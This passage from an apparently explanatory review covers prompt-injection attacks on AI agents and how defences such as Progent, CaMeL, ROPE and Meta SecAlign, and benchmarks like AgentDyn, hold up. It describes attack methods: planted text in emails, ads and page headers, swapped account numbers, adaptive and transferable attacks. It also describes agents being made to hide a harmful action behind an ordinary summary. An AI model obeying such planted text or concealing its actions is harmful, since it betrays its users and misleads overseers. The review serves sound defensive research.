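Tool Filter failed because the model left out tools that turned out to be needed later. Progent can add permissions during a task, so its poor result is more surprising. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that let the agent read messages and post to Slack. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. Progent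 applies any change that only removes permissions, but a change that adds permissions needs approval.

An injection in one of those messages might then lead the model to propose a permission to send the user's inbox to a stranger. The solver would correctly classify this as an expansion, but it would classify Alice's request the same way, so a person or another mechanism would still have to distinguish between the two.

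Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But few AgentDojo tasks depend on new permissions, so the 6% probably understates how often a user would have to approve or reject changes in tasks like AgentDyn's. Li and colleagues found that Progent's model also made errors in choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and that these errors accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

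Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and usefulness, but its attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn, and its utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. The effect of its training is hard to isolate. Without attacks, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks and the original Llama model completed only 10%, a difference that resistance to injection cannot explain. Attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 11.9% of the time against Llama, compared with 9.0% against Meta SecAlign. But Llama completed so few tasks that it would also struggle to complete an attacker's, so the training may have improved security more than this small difference suggests.

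### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Wang, Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they examined how defences are designed. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences could not support "context-dependent" tasks, in which the agent's next action depends on something it reads, although a few could with a person's help. They judged that the other seven, including Progent and DRIFT, could support these tasks without help. The losses of Progent and DRIFT on AgentDyn show that letting an agent change its plan does not ensure that it can finish its task.

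The review also introduced a benchmark, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on it with GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON, another defence that works on the agent's actions, stopped nearly all attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool. They did little against attacks that changed a value, such as an account number, in a call the user had requested. Both can recognise a payment the user never asked for, but it is much harder for them to detect that a requested payment is going to the wrong account.

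Progent's utility on AgentPI was below 30%. Agents using it finished in 79% of the time an undefended agent took, because Progent blocked many tasks early. Agents using Task Shield, which has another model check that each action serves the user's request, took about three times as long as undefended agents. A defence's speed is therefore informative only when reported with the share of tasks the agent completes.

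The tasks that most need a flexible defence, those where the user leaves decisions to outside content, are also the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request left open. With undefended GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In the two groups with more specific requests, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases.

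*ARGUS* (2026) introduced another benchmark of this kind, AgentLure, with ten context-dependent tasks in each of four environments. The user requests deliberately leave details unresolved, so the agent has to read something before deciding what to do.

### How far to trust AgentDyn

AgentDyn is so small that one task changes benign utility by 1.7 percentage points. Prompt sandwiching appeared to raise utility from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of only six tasks and could be due to chance. The collapse in utility under CaMeL, ProtectAI and Tool Filter is far too large to be due to chance. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that three areas cannot represent the variety of real work. Every AgentDyn task also requires replanning, so an assistant that mostly does routine jobs would lose less utility to a strict defence.

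AgentDyn also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask and then could not continue. With a real user, a question might have stopped an attack or let a blocked task proceed. AgentDyn therefore gives little evidence of how well Progent would work with a user who approves new permissions, or how soon that user would tire of the requests.

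Most of the main results come from older models and one generic attack text, which newer models have probably seen in training. Without any defence, that attack succeeded in 5.0% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Hand-adapted attacks raised the rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed 71.7% of tasks when it was not under attack. DRIFT cut this to 28.3%, Progent to 16.7% and CaMeL to zero. On these figures alone, the owner of an assistant running on this model should install none of these defences. But a familiar attack's low success rate is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, and the main advantage of a system-level defence is that its limits do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

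A defence's results also depend on the model it is used with. DRIFT's benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, was 30% with GPT-4o but 1.7% with the newer GPT-5.1. With Qwen3-235B, adding DRIFT raised benign utility from 23.3% to 36.7%. Someone choosing a defence would have to test it with the model they intend to use.

### Newer defences

Some newer defences reduce the agent's usefulness much less. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that lets the agent change its plan and checks where certain values came from. Three of the researchers also worked on AgentDyn.

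Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and sets a rule for which sources can supply each sensitive value, such as a payee's account number. One rule might accept a value only from the request, while another might also accept it from a sender the user named. When the agent tries to make a payment, ordinary code checks that the account number appears in an accepted source. The code identifies senders by authentication, such as a verified digital signature, because anyone can type a company's name into an email.

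If the user asks the assistant to pay "the bill from my electricity company", ROPE could accept the account number in the company's authenticated email and reject one in an email forged by a stranger. CaMeL's tags could in principle support a similar policy, but ROPE sets the rule for each request. ROPE cannot help if an attacker has taken over the company's real email account. Ma, Xiao and colleagues also exclude malicious tools from the attacks they consider.

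On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE's developers report 36.7% of tasks completed without attacks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and a 0.3% attack success rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced ROPE and several other defences in November 2026, and got less favourable results:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: benign utility | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Qwen3.5-35B: benign utility | Qwen3.5-35B: attack success |
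|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 50.4% | 68.3% | 32.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 5.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 91.1% |
| ROPE | 30.0% | 4.3% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| Evolved harness | 46.7% | 3.0% | 65.0% | 0.9% |

ROPE still kept about two thirds of each model's usefulness, much more than the older system-level defences. Progent's 91.1% attack success rate is hard to believe, since a defence that only blocks tool calls should not nearly triple successful attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran Progent without updating its rules during the task, so neither Progent result is a fair test of the current version.

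The last row is the researchers' own defence. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the harness, tested each version on AgentDyn, and built only on versions that kept the agent useful. The result is encouraging because attacks rarely succeeded and the agent lost almost no usefulness, and this also held for a model that was not used during the rewriting. But the harness was developed on AgentDyn's own tasks, so it may be less effective on others.

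*Kaer* (2026) takes another approach to replanning, for systems where one agent might be malicious. An agent that fails a step can report the reason only by choosing from a fixed list, so the planner can revise the plan without reading any text the agent wrote. This probably works best when the list covers the failures that occur.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's two-model design to agents that work through a screen. With larger commercial models, the protected agents retained up to 57% of normal performance, so a plan made in advance can sometimes be useful in a changing environment. An attacker could still mislead the quarantined model about what was on the screen and so influence which of the planned steps the agent took.

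Training has made less progress with small models. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to learn from its own failures under attack. The trained model outperformed the Meta SecAlign model of the same size on AgentDyn, but completed only 10% of tasks without an attack.

### Actions that bypass the defence

In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the agent can affect the environment only through tool calls, so a defence that checks tool calls covers every action. A deployed agent may also run programs that act without making another tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compared the decisions logged by security controls with the operating system's record of what agents did. Each control checked only the actions that passed through the point where it was installed.

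The classified products mostly used designs that cover fewer kinds of action. A defence could therefore score very well on a benchmark and still leave some of a real agent's actions unchecked. An organisation can reduce this gap by combining controls at different points or giving the agent fewer ways to act.

### Perfect scores from simple filters

Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked how sophisticated a defence has to be to pass the standard benchmarks. They tested two filters, which they call firewalls. The Minimizer strips the agent's requests of private information that the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to leave out suspected injections. Both use a language model that receives the user's task, and neither requires retraining.

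With GPT-4o, the Sanitizer alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero. The defended agent completed 69% of tasks under attack and 74% without attacks, compared with 83% for the undefended agent without attacks. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents to which the researchers had added attempts to steal data. It used far fewer input tokens than CaMeL and was about 2.5 times as fast on two of AgentDojo's areas.

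The Sanitizer produced no false alarms in the researchers' check, but AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions that it could remove by mistake. Its AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence that it would keep a helpful instruction, such as a bank's request for a one-time password.

The study also found faults in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so the agent cannot complete the user's task even if it ignores the attack. In another task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the check fails if that person receives more than one new message. Correcting such problems raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%. Part of this increase comes from a difference in definitions, because AgentDojo intentionally counts harmful side effects as failures.

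### When benchmarks overstate the risk

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen, then counted any call to one of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original figure therefore came from the benchmark adding the attacker's tools to the agent's selection.

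ASB also measured usefulness inaccurately. Its tools return fixed answers, and an agent can get full credit for calling the expected tools, even in the wrong order. Llama 70B could get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

Unrealistic placement of attacks can overstate risk too. One AgentDojo task puts the attacker's text in the middle of a personal website belonging to Dora, a harmless character. Li and colleagues object that Dora has no reason to attack her visitors. A stranger would have to break into the site to write there, but anyone might buy an advertisement on it, so AgentDyn puts the attacker's text for web pages only in advertising space.

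The choice also affects how fairly a benchmark tests defences. If an instruction appears in the main text of a trusted page, a defence has little evidence that the page's owner did not write it. An instruction in an advertisement gives the defence more evidence, because outsiders can fill that part of the page. But websites get hacked, and an agent may visit sites whose owners are malicious, so an attacker who controls the main text is worth testing as a separate case.

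Correcting these faults would not make the benchmarks' attacks stronger. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried three increasingly strong attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They adapted the last attack to the defence and counted a case as a success if any of the three worked. Attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and in 30% against the Sanitizer, which had blocked all of the benchmark's standard attacks on the same tasks.

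## What happens when attackers adapt and keep trying?

Researchers call an attack adaptive if someone wrote or adjusted it with the defence in mind, like the attacks that got past the Sanitizer. Real attackers can adapt too. The stranger who emails the bill-paying assistant can read about its defences, try different wordings and keep using whichever works.

### Why fixed attacks give only a lower bound

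Let p(a) be the probability that attack text a succeeds in one test case. Let S be a benchmark's fixed set of texts, and A the set of all texts the attacker could write. Since S is part of A,

highest p(a) in A ≥ highest p(a) in S ≥ average p(a) in S

Benchmarks usually report something like the average on the right, while a determined attacker looks for the maximum on the left. A low attack success rate may therefore only mean that the benchmark's attack texts are weak, though a high rate does show that the agent is vulnerable in that test. The inequality assumes the same test case and attacker access, so a benchmark can still overstate the risk in a deployment where these differ.

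Training a model to resist known attacks can widen the gap between how often a fixed attack succeeds and how often an adaptive one does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compared Meta SecAlign, which has had such training, with the original Llama 3.3 70B on 80 AgentDojo cases. The benchmark's standard attack text succeeded 35% of the time against Llama and 5% against Meta SecAlign. An automated attack that could revise its text after each failure succeeded in 100% of cases against Llama and 96% against Meta SecAlign. The training did slow this attack, raising the median number of tries before the first success from 14 to 37. But someone who saw only the fall from 35% to 5% would greatly overestimate how well the training protects against an attacker who keeps trying.

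Many newer models resist the standard text very well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eleven models against this text on adapted versions of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On the AgentDojo version, five models had attack success rates below 1%, while the worst, Inkling 1T, had 43.4%. Reflection's model, Beam, had rates of 3.1% and 3.6% on the two tests. Adding a short policy to the prompt, which told the agent to treat tool results as data, lowered these to 0.3% and zero with little effect on how many tasks Beam completed.

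Reflection AI also had the security company Gray Swan test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single injection attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios. The harnesses and tasks differed from those in the first tests, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference in results. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so it may not have found all of Beam's weaknesses.

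### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight agent defences they tested. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences. Eight of these protect agents against injection, and the researchers tested them on AgentDojo. The other four protect models in simpler settings, such as chat.

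In the AgentDojo tests, the automated attack could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case and received its responses. The table compares this attack with the benchmark's standard attack text for two of the four models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: standard text | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
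| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini gets the same perfect score on the standard text in every row, including the one with no defence, so these scores cannot show which defences help, if any. Under adaptive attack, the rates range from 47% to 81%.

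Knowing how a defence works can also help the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of its design and code.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their attack had advantages that someone who can only email the agent would lack, such as seeing the agent's tool calls and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score. The defences may therefore stop many casual attackers. Among attacks that eventually succeeded, MELON combined with GPT-5 Mini raised the median number of queries before success from 58 to 110.

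The study also left out Tool Filter, CaMeL and similar defences because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. Its results are therefore not evidence against these defences.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a human competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them.

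This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the automated attack had one run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the automated attack did better than the other two.

Often only a tiny share of individual submissions succeeded. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini and prompt sandwiching, the success rate was 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on how much reasoning the model did. An attacker who needs only one success can fail hundreds of times and still reach their goal.

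### Two public competitions

Gray Swan has run much larger competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which participants could attack as the agent's user or plant text for the agent to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one that covered only planted text.

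| | Spring 2025 competition | Indirect injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates per attempt are mostly a coincidence, since the competitions had different attackers, models and goals. In the 2025 competition, a success could be a forbidden action, leaked data or just prohibited text. The organisers also report success rates per user session instead of per attempt, which averaged 12.7% overall, 27.1% for planted text and 5.7% for direct attacks. Participants found successful attacks on every model and for every type of violation they were asked to cause.

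The later competition had stricter criteria for a successful attack. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep its final message from revealing this. For example, an agent might hide an important email from its user and then present an ordinary summary of the inbox.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so their results might differ in ordinary use.

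The attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are better understood as results for a particular contest than as an upper or lower bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound, and the attackers did have unusual advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But other rules lowered the rates. Participants sent only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. About 13% of those succeeded, and all the unsent attempts counted as failures. An attack that stole data could also count as a failure if it left a clue in the agent's final message.

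### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including two that were not in it. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked against Qwen3 VL 235B.

Attacks that had beaten robust models worked especially well against other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But the pattern may simply reflect that an attack that can beat a hard target is likely to beat easier ones.

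*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern and finds that models from the same developer have similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's work, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

Some attacks also need little change to work in a new setting. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Similarly, Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that a meaningful share of the 1,433 winning attacks in another 2026 competition did not depend on the agent's job.

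An attacker can therefore practise on one agent and use the result on another. Someone planning to attack the bill-paying assistant could set up a similar one, make hundreds of attempts where nobody is watching, and then send the user a single email containing an attack that worked.

However, old attacks become a fixed set when researchers reuse them to test a new model. The 2025 organisers built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks, and most of the 19 models they tested failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries. In the later study, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but nobody in the competition had written attacks for it.

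### Does a more capable model resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against higher-scoring models (r = −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

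Attacks succeeded less often against the more capable Claude models, with success rates of 0.5% against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The 2025 competition showed little benefit from size alone, as GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

These results fit the tool-poisoning tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, in which the developer's training seemed to matter more than the model's general capability. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the later competition, advises users in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* to compare models' security directly, because capability does not reliably predict it.

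### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.5% success rate that participants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, it is 39%. A success rate that looks negligible can therefore be a serious problem for an assistant that reads email from anyone.

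Real attack attempts are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that a single attempt on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after only 10 attempts and practically 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

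The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed on the first attempt in some scenarios and almost never in others, repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts in each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Resending the same text also adds little if the model rejects it for the same reason each time.

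An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so p rises over time. In the indirect injection competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks, even against the more robust models.

Detection can change the result far more than a small improvement in the model. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. If q is the chance of a block, an attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

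p ÷ (p + q) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

That is much lower than 63%, although the model is no better at resisting attacks. A limit of ten attempts would have a similar effect, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is about 10%.

But both calculations assume that the defender can tell that the attempts come from the same person. An attacker can reset the count by sending each email from a new address. The assistant's owner could limit the total number of emails from unknown senders, but this would sometimes delay a genuine bill from a new company. Limits on the user's mailbox also don't count the attempts an attacker makes on a practice copy of the assistant.

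### Results for newer models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in their system cards, but the figures often measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts without added safeguards. On the graphical interface, a persistent attacker often succeeded even with safeguards, which lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

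Later Claude models appear more robust. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the June 2026 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. The risk these rates imply depends on whether they are percentages of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% were the success rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

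Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark. These rankings don't show how often an attack would succeed against an assistant with access to a bank account.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's newer results, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came indirectly through tools or outside content.

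*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the second figure is a rate per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 independent attempts. The direct figure matters little to the owner of the bill-paying assistant, because the stranger cannot type into its chat.

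Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has also failed some injection tests. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to include successful attacks on this model. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that attacks work, but its claim suggests that other benchmarks may have become too easy for the strongest models.

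### Newer contests and what they lack

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models, because old attacks quickly lose their value as tests. Gray Swan also gives AI developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so a later model may have learned to resist them. Reflection AI lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the new version of Gray Swan's contest platform, the Arena, is aimed at agents and offers $300,000 in prizes.

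Reflection AI is also sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for indirect injection attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that people use. The company calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, though it has a stake in the event. Testing production harnesses should show how much their permission checks and filters add to the model's own resistance, which most earlier contests could not measure.

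Neither contest put real accounts at risk. Agents in the 2025 contest used simulated tools, and those in the later one received tool results that were prepared in advance or generated by a language model. Participants never had to get past a bank's fraud checks or find a way to receive stolen money. They also started with scenarios that were ready to attack, whereas a criminal first has to find a suitable assistant and learn what it can do.

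Prize money says little about what an attack would cost a criminal. The prizes came to about $3 per successful attack in the 2025 competition and $5 in the later one, but a contest also attracts people who want practice or recognition. For a criminal, an attempt pays if

p × gain > cost of one attempt

An attack on the bill-paying assistant with a 1% chance of stealing 84 euros is worth trying if it costs less than 84 cents, and sending an email costs far less than that. Developing the attack, moving the money and risking arrest would matter more to an attacker, and the contests measured none of these.

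They also did not test defenders who respond during an attack. An organisation that notices strange payment requests can block the sender, withdraw the agent's access to the bank or add a check before the next payment. But it may notice nothing for weeks, especially if the agent's messages look normal. To measure this, a contest would need to give a defending team only the information an ordinary organisation would have, and record how long each attack went undetected and how much damage it did in that time.

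## What has gone wrong in deployed agents?

A contest with simulated accounts can't show whether criminals attack real agents or how much damage they do. The public evidence is uneven. Researchers searching the web have found instructions planted for agents, but these searches don't show whether any agent followed them. Security companies have shown that attacks on widely used products can work, usually by using their own test accounts, but this isn't evidence that criminals have tried the same attacks. Few public cases involve an attacker who did real damage with an agent's help. In the largest, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, people disagree about how much the AI tool mattered.

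### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. When the researchers checked the matches from the crawl, more than half were harmless, many of them from pages such as tutorials about prompt injection. After adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they had confirmed a total of 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

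Only the crawl is broad enough to suggest how common these instructions are. It contained 9,676 affected pages, or about 8 per million. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would find one about every three and a half years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker targeting a particular agent would put the instructions where that agent is likely to look. Some kinds of site, including job boards and shops, had higher rates even among popular sites.

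Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in images, behind logins, or on pages that show them only to AI agents. It would also miss text that reads like an ordinary step in a task, such as the planted directions in the benchmark by Liao and colleagues. In 99% of the confirmed cases, the text was written to replace the model's task outright. The search phrases mostly target that kind of text, so the 99% figure is not evidence that subtler attacks are rare.

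### What the instructions ask for

The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, and a host is roughly one website or server.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
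| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these are not attacks as benchmarks define them. A site owner who tells AI crawlers not to copy users' biographies is making a reasonable request in an unusual place. A form that asks any AI filling it in to include a certain word is meant to catch automated applicants. An agent that ignored all such text would be safer, but it would also ignore site owners' legitimate requests.

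The people who plant instructions also differ from the attackers in most tests. In the crawl, site operators had written 80.6% of the instructions, and another 17.6% were in material that others had placed on the site, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% (220 instructions) were in comments and other posts by ordinary users. Benchmarks such as WASP and RedTeamCUA assume the attacker is an ordinary user of this kind. This is sensible to test because a stranger can plant instructions on a trusted site that way, but it was uncommon among the instructions this search could find.

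There are probably fewer people involved than hosts. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, with almost exactly one page per host, which suggests a single operator or shared software.

A typical instruction from this collection would spoil the bill-paying assistant's summary rather than empty an account. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the rarer instructions often target customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and payment systems. Another 157 instructions contained commands, such as one to delete a database's tables, and a single successful command could do more damage than thousands of nonsense summaries.

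### Why presence does not show success

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical details the server sends with the page). Others were hidden by methods such as tiny or low-contrast text, which brought the hidden share to about 87%. Hidden text is less likely to alarm a human visitor, but the agent may not receive it either. About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, which an agent that works from screenshots or the page's text never receives.

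The researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page and presented it in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models in 0.6%.

Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, so a harness that does this to save tokens may make attacks easier. Some of the low rates are misleading, though. When models received the server's full response, they followed the instruction in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs failed with an error because the input was too long for some models.

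These runs measured summaries by models without tools, so they don't show whether an agent would have gone on to send an email or make a payment. The rate for such actions could be higher or lower. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text. This doesn't show that the instructions worked, because an instruction that never worked could stay on a page just as long.

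Figures from security vendors and developers need similar care. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the starting number, it is unclear whether the increase is large or trivial. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports secondhand that 98% of assessed agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. The bill-paying assistant needs all three to do its job. The figure measures the share of agents an attacker could try to exploit, not the share that have been attacked.

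### Messages that steered commercial agents

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, is probably the best-known case of planted text working against a major product. Copilot searches a user's messages and files to answer questions. If it retrieved an attacker's email, text planted in the email could make it leak other data the user was allowed to see. A paper cited by Khodayari and colleagues calls this the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

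More than a year later, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed a similar weakness in five agentic browsers with a group of zero-click attacks called PleaseFix. Cloud Security Alliance reports that when a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox, the attack stole the user's Gmail data and shared their Google Drive. The user had asked only for a summary, but the agent also had the authority to share files.

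Other tests of browser agents give a rough idea of how widespread the weakness is. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test in which four of seven products were vulnerable to attacks that made the agent hand over personal data. This result doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded. The other three products may be more secure, or may only have resisted the attacks in that test.

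Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already demonstrated such failures in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They attacked popular commercial and open-source agents with methods that required no knowledge of machine learning. For example, a forum post could lead a web agent to a malicious site, where the agent gave away private data. The researchers chose the attacks as illustrations, so the study shows that products of early 2025 could fail in these ways, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

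### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

In April 2026, LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, would accept any instruction from another extension that the user had installed and that could run code on Anthropic's website. The flaw is known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

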